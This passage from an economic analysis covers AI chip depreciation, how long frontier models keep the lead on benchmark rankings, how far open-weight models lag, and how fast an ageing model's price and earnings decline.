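| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | 37% | $7,100 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | 45% | $5,800 |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | $12,000 | $6,700 | 56% | $4,700 |

The chip earns about $101,000 in total, half of it in the first two years, and pays for itself after about 17 months. Straight-line depreciation charges $13,300 over those two years, a third less than depreciation in proportion to the cash earned would. The owner's profit therefore looks too high at first and too low later.

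Zeoli recommends another standard method, sum-of-years-digits, which charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. For a single chip, the charge would equal 35% of the year's cash in the first year, 54% in the second and only 16% in the last, so Zeoli's claim that it follows the cash within a few points throughout is wrong in that case.

Some of his assumptions are generous, and he leaves out interest. A data centre charges for space whether or not anyone is renting the chip, so counting the idle hours would add almost $1,000 a year to the cost. Rents may also keep falling. If they dropped by 18% a year after the fourth year, the six-year total would be about $94,000, with 54% of it in the first two years.

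The purchase date matters much more than any of these. At the October 2025 contract rate of $1.70, the same chip would make only about $8,000 a year and take five years to pay back $40,000, although a buyer by then might have paid less for it. Because rents rose afterwards, an owner who signed new contracts in 2026 would have earned more in the second year than in the first. The high early income in Zeoli's figures partly reflects the unusually high rents of 2023, so chips bought at other times won't necessarily follow the same pattern.

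Lenders seem to plan for early repayment. Zeoli reports that they expect loans backed by GPUs to be paid off in three to five years, usually while a customer is still under contract. Nvidia has also promised some neoclouds a minimum price for six years. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour, compared with a market price of $4.00 for a six-year contract. A neocloud relying on the guarantee would make little or no return, but it could still repay its debts. The guarantee is better evidence of Nvidia's confidence than Huang's remarks, because Nvidia loses money if prices fall below the minimum. It is also evidence that lenders want protection against a large fall in prices.

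### The dispute over company accounts

The large cloud companies used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now mostly use five or six. According to theCUBE Research, Amazon was the first to lengthen its estimate, and six years was common by 2023. However, Amazon depreciates its servers over five years, and Microsoft gives only a range of two to six. The companies made most of these changes before the surge in AI spending, so their estimates rest largely on experience with ordinary servers, which improve more slowly than AI servers.

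Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the new estimates of how long chips last are much too high. In late 2025 he called understating depreciation in this way "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

For example, a company that buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of $16.7 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the expense should be $33.3 billion a year, so the company overstates its profits by $16.7 billion in each of the first three years. It then has to write off the remaining $50 billion, which makes the total cost the same either way.

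Cooper doesn't think the estimates are unreasonable. He points out that a company planning to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected resale price before spreading the cost, which can make the gap between a three-year and a six-year schedule smaller than it looks. Companies that overestimate useful lives also have to record the loss eventually. When Amazon shortened some useful lives, it took about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early.

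Cooper accepts that early depreciation of AI equipment may be too low, but he blames the accounting rules. International rules require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately when they have different lives, but American rules don't. A company can therefore report too little depreciation at first without misleading anyone about how long it expects to use its equipment.

Kshirsagar worries more about competition than about investors. In his example, Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware. Depreciating it over six years instead of three cuts the annual charge from about $13 billion to $6.5 billion. He calls the difference a subsidy, which lets large companies and the AI developers they back offer low prices while customers are choosing suppliers. By the time the companies have to report the deferred costs, customers may find it too hard to switch.

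If Kshirsagar were right, long depreciation schedules would help turn a short lead into a lasting one. But depreciation doesn't give Microsoft any cash, since it has to pay for the chips whichever schedule it uses. A longer schedule can help only indirectly, by making profits look better, which makes it easier to raise money. Kshirsagar mentions this too, and it is the more convincing part of his argument. His estimate of the chips' life is also hard to reconcile with later evidence. An H100 bought in 2023 is now three years old and, on Zeoli's figures, still makes about $12,000 a year.

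Chip operators mostly reject the short estimates. Stephen Balaban, chief technology officer of the neocloud Lambda, told a podcast that Lambda still uses GPUs whose cost it has fully written off, and called the idea of a three-year life "completely false". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says that better software keeps old hardware productive. Operators know their own equipment better than outsiders do, but assuming longer lives also raises their companies' reported profits. The Balaban quote comes from MBI Deep Dives, which also cites data from one fleet in which identical GPUs lost value at rates that varied by 30–45% between customers, so it may be a mistake to look for a single industry-wide figure.

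In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) says he thinks both sides have mixed up separate questions. The fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that its owner spread the cost sensibly, and neither fact proves that buying it was a good investment. To see how much an outsider could learn, he estimated the makeup of Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent out computing power and has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has. He wants companies to give investors the information they need to answer each question separately.

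He also explains why rents can't show how fast chips lose value for a company like Meta. Rents and resale prices show what a chip would be worth to someone else. Meta uses many of its chips to rank advertisements, where they may be worth far more than on the market, but only Meta can see the figures. A better measure of obsolescence is what it would cost to buy the same capability today.

Rajgopal's most useful measure for racing is maintenance spending, a term he takes from Warren Buffett. It is what a company has to spend just to keep its competitive position and sales, and it can be larger than depreciation. If rivals are buying better chips, a developer may have to buy them too, even while its old ones still work and are profitable. A developer with long-lived chips therefore still faces the Red Queen effect, but it can add new chips to its old ones instead of replacing them.

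The evidence so far is against a useful life of one to three years. Burry may still be right that companies are recording too little depreciation in the early years, because a chip that works for six years can earn most of its money in the first three. It is harder to tell whether the chips companies are buying now will stay useful for six years, because most of them are very new.

### The age of the fleet

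When purchases grow quickly, most of the chips in use are young, however long each one lasts. Suppose purchases grow at a yearly rate g and every chip lasts six years. The share of chips that are less than two years old is

(1 − (1 + g)^−2) / (1 − (1 + g)^−6).

If purchases grow 50% a year, the share is 0.556/0.912, or 61%. If they don't grow, every year's purchases are the same size, so the share is two sixths, or 33%.

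| Yearly growth in purchases | Share under two years old | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 3.0 years |
| 25% | 49% | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 61% | 1.9 years |
| 75% | 70% | 1.6 years |

Recent growth has been towards the bottom of the table. By Zeoli's figures, total capital spending by the four largest buyers rose 65%, from about $230 billion in 2024 to $380 billion in 2025. Their plans for 2026 came to about $670 billion, which would be a further rise of 76%. These totals include buildings and other equipment as well as chips.

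A company looks more profitable when its chips are new, because new chips earn the most and straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year. Using the earnings of his H100, Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash a fleet earns when the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow at all. A company that went from that growth rate to zero would see its profit margin shrink by about nine points over several years, even if rents held steady and no chip failed. That gives managers who care about reported profits another reason to keep buying chips.

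Fast growth also weakens the evidence from old chips. If the fleet grows 50% a year, chips in their sixth year make up less than 5% of it. The A100's rent shows that customers will pay for six-year-old chips when there are few of them and other chips are in short supply. Chips bought in 2026 will reach the same age in 2032, when owners will need to find customers for many times as many of them.

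## How long a model stays ahead of its rivals

The best AI model usually loses first place within two months. Epoch AI measured this by counting the days between each record score on its index and the next. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Another 17 models had led by June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Of those, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

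The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* mentions that GPT-4 may have been exceptional for its time. The straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the record-setting models of 2023 to early 2025 reaches GPT-4's score only in September 2023, six months after its release. GPT-4 therefore owed about half of its year in first place to being ahead of the trend, so we can't conclude that competition became seven times as fierce.

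Leads haven't clearly become shorter since then. The median lead was 62 days for models that took first place in 2024 and 55 days for those that did so in 2025. With six models in one group and seven in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What counts as losing the lead

Under Epoch AI's rule, any higher score ends a lead, even if the difference is smaller than the margin of error. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead from o3 by less than half a point, even though a typical score could be off by two or three points either way.

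Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, and this sometimes changes which model was ahead at an earlier date. In its data from the early summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was still first with 161.3, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 with 161.0. By September, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 and Fable 5 had 162.5, so under the revised scores Fable 5 had led since June 9.

Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads, though the effect might be larger. The table applies four rules to the September scores. It excludes GPT-4 and any lead that had not yet ended.

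| What ends a lead | Median lead |
|---|---|
| Any higher score | 48 days |
| A score at least 2 points higher | 100 days |
| A score at least 3 points higher | 84 days |
| A higher score from another company | 90 days |

The second and third rows are based on only seven or eight leads each, which is why the stricter rule can give the shorter median. A fixed number of points is also cruder than a significance test. But both rows suggest that a leading model becomes clearly second-best after about three months.

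The last row is the most relevant to racing because it measures how long rivals need to catch up. In eight of the 17 changes at the top, a company replaced its own model. OpenAI's o3 was first for only 55 days, but no other company beat its score for 216 days. The measure slightly overstates the time rivals need because it ignores near misses. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days. If near misses that close count as catching up, the median drops to about 78 days.

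### Rankings by popular vote

LMArena, now called Arena, rates models by public vote. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Smith, who summarised an LMArena analysis on the site AIgazine, the average leader since mid-2023 has kept first place for about 35 days. Most leaders dropped out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten after about seven. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz gives an average of 41 days for frontier models.

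LMArena's figure is lower than Epoch AI's because the top spot changed more often on LMArena. At 35 days each, there would have been about 26 spells in first place on LMArena between mid-2023 and the start of 2026, compared with 14 leaders on Epoch AI's index. The choice between a mean and a median doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4's long lead raises the mean on Epoch AI's index to about 70 days, twice LMArena's.

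This likely has three causes. LMArena's ratings shift as votes come in, so two closely matched models can swap places even when neither company has released anything. Voters also respond to tone and layout, which a developer can change in a minor update. Finally, Epoch AI scores only models with results on enough benchmarks, which keeps many minor versions off its index.

The two rankings agree much more closely on how quickly former leaders fall in rank. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 fell out of the top five after 4.3 months and out of the top ten after 6.4 months. By mid-August 2026, a year after its release, 40 models scored higher.

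Dropping out of the top ten made GPT-5 look further behind than it was, because developers release so many versions of each model. Four of the ten models that pushed it out came from OpenAI. After a year, GPT-5 was 12.5 points behind the leader, a little less than a year of normal progress.

### Release schedules and the autumn of 2026

Seven weeks is close to the time a single company takes between releases. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in six steps between August 2025 and July 2026, or one every eight weeks. Anthropic released a new version of Opus about every 60 days between November 2025 and July 2026.

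Model releases have become more frequent. Epoch AI has scores for 15 models released from June to August 2025 and 24 released in the same months of 2026. In late October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded new entries on three consecutive days, though some were for models already in another of the site's rankings.

However, the top model didn't change more often as releases increased. Of the 24 models released in the summer of 2026, only Claude Fable 5 set a record, and it was still first on September 1, after 84 days. Most of the others were cheaper models or came from developers that were still catching up.

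The top of the index changed faster in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, partly because of a record 170 in mathematics. But Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164, so Anthropic kept its lead for customers who wanted a programming model.

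By October 23, Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points, which Mantell and Stewart described as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

Fable 5.2 led Astra by 5 points. The lead would have been 8 points under Astra's original score, but Epoch AI had by then raised that score to 169. Fable 5.1's score had also risen from 164 to 166 by October, though the model had not changed. These revisions may be partly due to Epoch AI's move to a new statistical method for the index. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores are best compared within the same edition of the index.

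Even 5 points is probably the largest jump at the top since o1 in December 2024. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes more than four months to rise that far. Fable 5.2 could therefore stay first for longer than usual, unless a rival makes a similar jump.

If Fable 5.1 also led for a while before Astra, there were three leads in the 153 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. They would average 51 days, almost exactly the average for the previous two years.

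### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models take longer to catch up than the leading companies do. Epoch AI first estimated their average lag at about three months, using data from January 2023 to October 2025. In a later study covering January 1 to May 28, 2026, it estimated four months, or six if an open-weight model must score higher to count as caught up.

In the later study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last day when no closed model was better. On May 28 that open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0 in the September data. Closed models first beat that score on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.1. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was 191 days behind, or 6.3 months.

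The more lenient rule allows for error in the scores. The likely score ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, so the two models might count as level. The lag would then be 5.5 months, measured from December 11, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro.

The lag may not have grown from three months to four. The first estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also switched from averaging over scores in its first study to averaging over days in its second, and the two methods can give different answers for the same models.

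Suppose the frontier takes twelve months to rise 5 points and then three months to rise another 5. The follower is ten months behind during the first stretch and two during the second. The average lag over scores is six months, because each stretch covers 5 points. The average lag over days is 8.4 months, because the slow stretch lasts four times as long.

The lag can also change quickly. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model to within the margin of error, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, putting it 4.4 months behind under the stricter rule.

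### Four months or 8 points

At the index's long-run pace, a four-month lag should mean a gap of 4.7 points, but the average gap in early 2026 was 8. Most of the difference comes from the lenient rule used to measure the lag. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which would mean a gap of 7 points.

The frontier was also rising faster than usual. Between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose 8.7 points in 156 days, a rate of 20 points a year. At a rate of 16 points a year over the whole period, six months of progress would equal 8 points. Epoch AI estimates the gap at 7 to 11 points, so six months at that rate may account for all of it.

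The mismatch is even larger in the first study, where an average gap of 7 points and a lag of 3.5 months together imply progress of 24 points a year. The index rose far more slowly than that over those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, but the earlier rate was low.

The lenient rule is again partly responsible, because in that study DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Averaging over scores probably mattered too. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up, but the frontier rose so little in that time that this delay hardly affected the average. The study's range for the gap, 0 to 14 points, is too wide for a precise comparison anyway.

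The two measures can agree when the scores are clear. When Kimi K3 came out, it was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, and 133 days behind under the stricter rule. That works out to 14 points a year.

The gap in points is more useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a closed model, because it measures how much better the model is today. The lag in months matters more to a developer deciding whether to race, since it indicates how long an advantage might last.

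### Public and private tests

Open-weight models appear further behind on tests whose questions are secret. In spring 2026 they were roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

These figures come from 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, the lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model first reaching it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The benchmarks provide about 110 such pairs.

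This method only counts gaps that open-weight models have already closed. It shows how long ago closed models were as good as open-weight models are now, which may differ from how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models.

The most likely reason for the difference is training towards public tests. A developer may fail to remove the test questions from its training data, or may keep adjusting a model until its public scores improve. Either raises the score more than the ability the test is meant to measure. Closed developers can do the same, but they have more business customers, whose experience gives them another target. If training on test-like problems also raises scores on private tests, the lag in everyday work could be longer still.

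Private tests have biases of their own, and several make open-weight models look too far behind:

- **Hosting.** To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly less well.
- **Leaks.** OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and some closed models may have had contact with other private questions through earlier testing.
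- **Luck.** The first model to reach a score has often had a good run, and testers try more closed models, which gives closed developers more chances.

The true lag is therefore probably longer than Epoch AI's four months and may be shorter than ten. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. That growth is better evidence that open-weight models have been falling behind than the change from three months to four.

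### Models that run on a gaming card

An open-weight model that matches a closed one may still need a data centre to run, so Epoch AI also looked at models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming graphics card, using data up to August 2025. It fitted one trend line to the best of these small models and another to the best models of any size, then measured the average distance between the lines.

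| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena ratings | 12.4 months |

A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, has 29.8 gibibytes of memory. A compressed model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 gibibytes. Epoch AI allowed another 6.6 for the text that the model is working on and 2 for other software, so a model of this size nearly fills the card's memory.

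The 6.6 gibibytes are enough for about 8,000 tokens, or pieces of words. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer, which would need about 15 gibibytes. The largest model that fits would then have around 25 billion parameters, so the practical lag for hard problems was probably longer than the lag in the table.

The first three rows aren't independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both exams. The lag in LMArena ratings is much longer, perhaps because small models do better on exams than in conversation. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, but developers of closed models may tune them to LMArena's voters.

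Small models were catching up with the frontier at the time, because they improved by 125 LMArena rating points a year while frontier models improved by 80. But this estimate is more than a year old, and the best open-weight developers may not keep making models this small.

If this pattern still holds, anyone with a gaming computer can run something close to the previous year's best model, and no government or company can withdraw it afterwards. A new capability therefore stays limited to a few users for only a short time, even when nobody catches up with the leader.

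### What public rankings miss

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known criticism of LMArena, argues that makers of closed models had better access to the site's data than makers of open ones, which made it easier to tune their models to the site. Its other complaints, as summarised by the software developer Simon Willison, are that companies could test unreleased versions in private, that LMArena put models from Google and OpenAI into far more contests than most, and that it stopped testing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, which affected open models most.

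Private testing matters because ratings are partly luck. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will on average be about 8 points too high. If the company could publish that rating, it could take first place without making a better model.

LMArena replied that it had designed its policy to prevent such selective reporting. Collecting fresh votes on the released version would remove the luck, but a developer would still benefit from learning in private which version voters like best. Some short leads on LMArena may therefore reflect good tuning to the site.

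Removing old models from contests also causes a problem, because nobody then compares them directly with newer ones. The exact ranks that Smith reports for older models, 56th for o1 and 139th for Claude 3 Opus, therefore mean little. Epoch AI's index is less exposed to these problems because it combines more than 50 benchmarks, but it includes scores that developers report themselves, and many of its benchmarks are public.

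Public rankings can't include a model that its developer keeps private. OpenAI first presented o3 on December 20, 2024, three days after releasing o1, but didn't release o3 until April 16, 2025. Among public models, o1 led for 98 days and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for about three weeks, but OpenAI probably had a better model internally than either for much of that time.

The index can also be late to show a change in the lead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and Epoch AI's data from that summer list an early version of the model without a score. If the model was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic took the lead weeks before the index showed it.

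Unreleased models make a model's time in first place hard to interpret. A developer with a better model in reserve can release it as soon as a rival takes first place. The public record will then show a short lead for the rival, even if the developer had the better model all along.

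## How fast an ageing model loses its earning power

A model can still earn money after it loses first place, because most buyers don't use the best one. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. Between November 2025 and May 2026, about 84% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the week's best. The figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it probably understates demand for top models.

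An ageing model earns less when its developer cuts the price or when customers move to something newer. Most of the research is about prices.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given score on each of six benchmarks, using data up to March 2025. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. For example, matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

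The highest rates are a poor guide to the typical rate. They all come from trends that start after January 2024, some of which cover only a few months. The trend for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond is based on four models released between May and December 2024. The study also left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mentions this weakness and puts the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Roodman's thirteenfold estimate from September 2026 is somewhat higher.

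Prices fall fastest for the best performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of a score in the top group on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of a score in the bottom group fell only 1.7-fold. A developer therefore loses its price advantage soonest on its most advanced abilities.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by estimating how the typical list price per token changed for models of the same ability, instead of following only the cheapest. That price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%, and it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also reports slow declines in token prices.

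| What the study measures | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Cheapest tokens at a fixed score, to March 2025 (Epoch AI, median) | 2.1 months |
| Lowest cost of a fixed score (Roodman) | 3.2 months |
| Cost of a fixed level of ability (Epoch AI, early 2026) | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Token price of economy models (Du) | 13 months |
| Typical token price at fixed ability (Zhu) | 16 months |
| Token price of mid-tier models (Du) | 19 months |
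| List price of one and the same model (Zhu) | About 10 years |

Tracking the cheapest model explains only part of the difference. Even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by just 37% to 57% a year. The rest may come from measuring the price per token instead of per finished task. In the FrontierMath example, the whole saving came from using fewer tokens, and a per-token price index would have risen. Zhu also tried to measure the price per task, but had too little data to tell whether it had fallen.

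The last row is the most useful for judging what an old model earns. Developers rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, and *The Price of Progress* found only one such change among closed models. Instead, a developer releases a better model at a similar price, or an equally good one for much less. Some large customers get private discounts that list prices don't show, but an old model probably loses most of its income because customers leave.

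### Why the price falls

Better algorithms, cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins can all lower the price of a given ability. *The Price of Progress* separates these causes by looking at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run, so shrinking margins can't explain much of the fall in their price. Cheaper hardware accounts for a fall of about 30% a year, and the rest is a rough measure of the effect of better algorithms. The difference between how fast prices fall for open-weight models and for all models gives a rough measure of the effect of margins.

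| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Algorithms | Hardware | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The three factors in each row multiply to the total. Algorithms matter most on both benchmarks, though this broad category includes distillation and better training data. The hardware figure fits newer data from Epoch AI, in which chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The estimate for margins is the weakest. The error ranges for open-weight models and all models overlap, so margins may not have shrunk, and Epoch AI's older study found no clear evidence that they had.

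Only some of this progress makes an old model cheaper to run. Its developer can lower the cost of each answer by using newer chips and better software. But many of the savings come from training a smaller model to do the same job, which doesn't reduce the cost of running the larger one.

*The Price of Progress* found that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark cost 3 to 18 times more each year, mostly because models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Some customers will stay with an older model because they can't justify the price of the new one.

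### Where the customers go

Spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, suggest that customers move to a new top model slowly. Tunguz reports that a month after its launch, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11% of their spending on Anthropic. Fable 5 tokens therefore cost almost twice as much on average as Anthropic's other tokens, but the other models still earned most of the revenue. Some of those models were cheaper alternatives rather than older models, so the figures don't show how quickly any one model lost customers.

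It is less clear how much price matters. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price goes with 0.5–0.7% more usage. This is weak evidence that developers can keep prices high, because the study compares different models, and the cheap ones are often worse. It can't show what would happen if one model's price fell. Tunguz thinks Ramp's customers do respond to price. The six models that carried 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of August 2026 offered about 77% of the best model's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

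Growth in total usage can also hide how quickly a model is losing market share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly usage on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, to 58 trillion in July 2026. Open-weight and other models took market share from the largest closed developers, but usage of closed models also rose.

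That is growth of about 23-fold a year. If an old model's share of a market growing that fast halves every two months, its own usage would take about eight months to halve. OpenRouter itself was probably attracting new customers, so the whole market may have grown more slowly, in which case the model's usage would halve sooner.

### What a model has to earn back

A developer recovers the cost of research and training from gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of inference. If a model's gross profit starts at G a month and halves every h months, then over its whole life it earns

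total = G × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × G × h.

Total profit is finite even if the model stays on sale forever. If profit starts at $200 million a month, the total is about $577 million with a half-life of two months and $1.73 billion with a half-life of six months.

| Half-life | Total gross profit | Share earned in first four months | Time to repay $500 million | Time to repay $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
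| 2 months | $577 million | 75% | 5.8 months | Never |
| 6 months | $1.73 billion | 37% | 3 months | 7.5 months |

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. The company took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference, for a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and offices used up nearly all of that, leaving little to cover the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release.

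A gross profit of $2 billion in four months is $500 million a month. If monthly profit had started at that level and then declined, it would have needed a half-life of about seven months for OpenAI to earn back the $5 billion.

The comparison is rough. OpenAI doesn't publish income by model, so the $6 billion includes everything it sold, and the company's income was rising at the time. The choice of which research to count is also arbitrary. GPT-5 built on earlier reasoning models, and some of the research counted in the $5 billion will benefit later models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, which are hard to assign to any single model.

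But the conclusion doesn't depend on the cost of serving free users, who accounted for 40–50% of OpenAI's inference spending. Excluding that cost, gross profit would have been $3.6–4 billion, still less than the $5 billion development bill. Sevilla and colleagues also extended the calculation to February 2026 to include GPT-5.2. Gross profit reached about $4 billion, but the development bill rose to more than $7 billion. At the $700 million a month OpenAI was then making, it would have needed at least four more months to cover the bill, and any new release during those months would have added to it.

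Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei are more optimistic. They argue that each model pays for itself and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example in which a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year. That same year, the company spends $1 billion on a successor, so it reports an $800 million loss. The successor then brings in $2 billion.

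This is a good reason not to judge a model by its company's annual loss, but the example leaves out the cost of inference. At the 30% gross margin that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, $200 million of revenue leaves only $60 million to repay the $100 million. The margin would have to be at least 50% to repay all of it.

Anthropic's finances in 2026 support Altman and Amodei's view better than GPT-5's did. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when it took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, including the training of new models. Revenue from the models on sale that quarter covered work on their successors, which probably cost more to develop.

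The improvement didn't continue in the third quarter. The research firm Sacra puts revenue at $1.72 per dollar of computing and infrastructure costs, and says Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz considers that slow for Anthropic and attributes it partly to the company's models having become weaker relative to its rivals'.

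The amount each model has to earn back also keeps rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* says Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If a developer whose costs grow that fast replaces its main model every four months, each model has to earn about 1.6 times as much as the last.

### How long old models stay on sale

AI companies often keep selling a model long after they have released a better one, though the time varies a lot. OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o in late 2025, well over a year after its release. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus generally available through its API for nearly two years, until January 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, which was unusually expensive to run, from its API after less than five months.

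A developer that is short of chips may retire a model that is still profitable. Suppose a chip makes $3 an hour after running costs when it serves an old model and $5 when it serves a new one. If the new model has enough customers, the developer gains $2 an hour for each chip it switches. A chip shortage can therefore shorten a model's commercial life, although it can also keep the chips themselves in profitable use for longer.

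Companies that host other developers' models drop old ones too. *The Price of Progress* found that the lowest available price of an old model sometimes rose because the cheap hosts had stopped offering it.

### What customers build on a model

A business that uses an AI model usually adds work of its own. It may fine-tune the model (train it further on the company's examples), write long prompts, connect the model to its databases and reorganise jobs around it.

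Some of this work lasts longer than the model. The examples used for fine-tuning and the tests for judging answers can be useful for years. Fine-tuning itself changes one set of weights, so a company has to repeat it for a new model, and when a developer retires a closed model, the fine-tuned versions usually go too. Prompts are easier to move, but the company has to check that they still work.

Switching costs help keep old models in use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, lists these costs among the factors that affect demand, along with how much testing customers have already done on a model. A bank that has spent six months testing a model for loan applications may keep using it even when a better one costs less.

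Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, builds this into a model of when a business should adopt AI. The business can install a system now, run a small pilot, or wait until it sees how good the next generation is. Installing is expensive and the money can't be recovered. The most important parameter is ρ, the share of later progress that an installed system captures without a second round of installation costs. If the frontier is at m₀ today and at M later, the system performs as if the frontier were at

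m₀ + ρ(M − m₀).

ρ would be close to 0 for a fine-tuned model integrated into one supplier's software, and close to 1 for a system that lets its owner swap models easily.

In Tewari's numerical example, today's frontier is 1 and installing costs 2. The system yields 0.8 in the first period, and the business gains skill by running it. Money in the second period is worth 5% less. The value of installing now is then

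−0.25 + 0.95 × ρ × (expected M − 1).

If a business expects the frontier to rise by 80%, installing a rigid system (ρ = 0.2) is worth −0.10 and installing a flexible one (ρ = 0.8) is worth 0.36. Waiting is worth 0.01, because the business can still decide not to install if progress disappoints. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing at first, but the business learns how to use AI from it, and it is worth 0.12 overall. The business should therefore install the system now if it is flexible, and run only a pilot if it is rigid.

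Tewari's figures also give the smallest ρ at which installing now is the better choice.

| Expected rise in the frontier | ρ needed to beat waiting | ρ needed to beat both waiting and a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | 66% |
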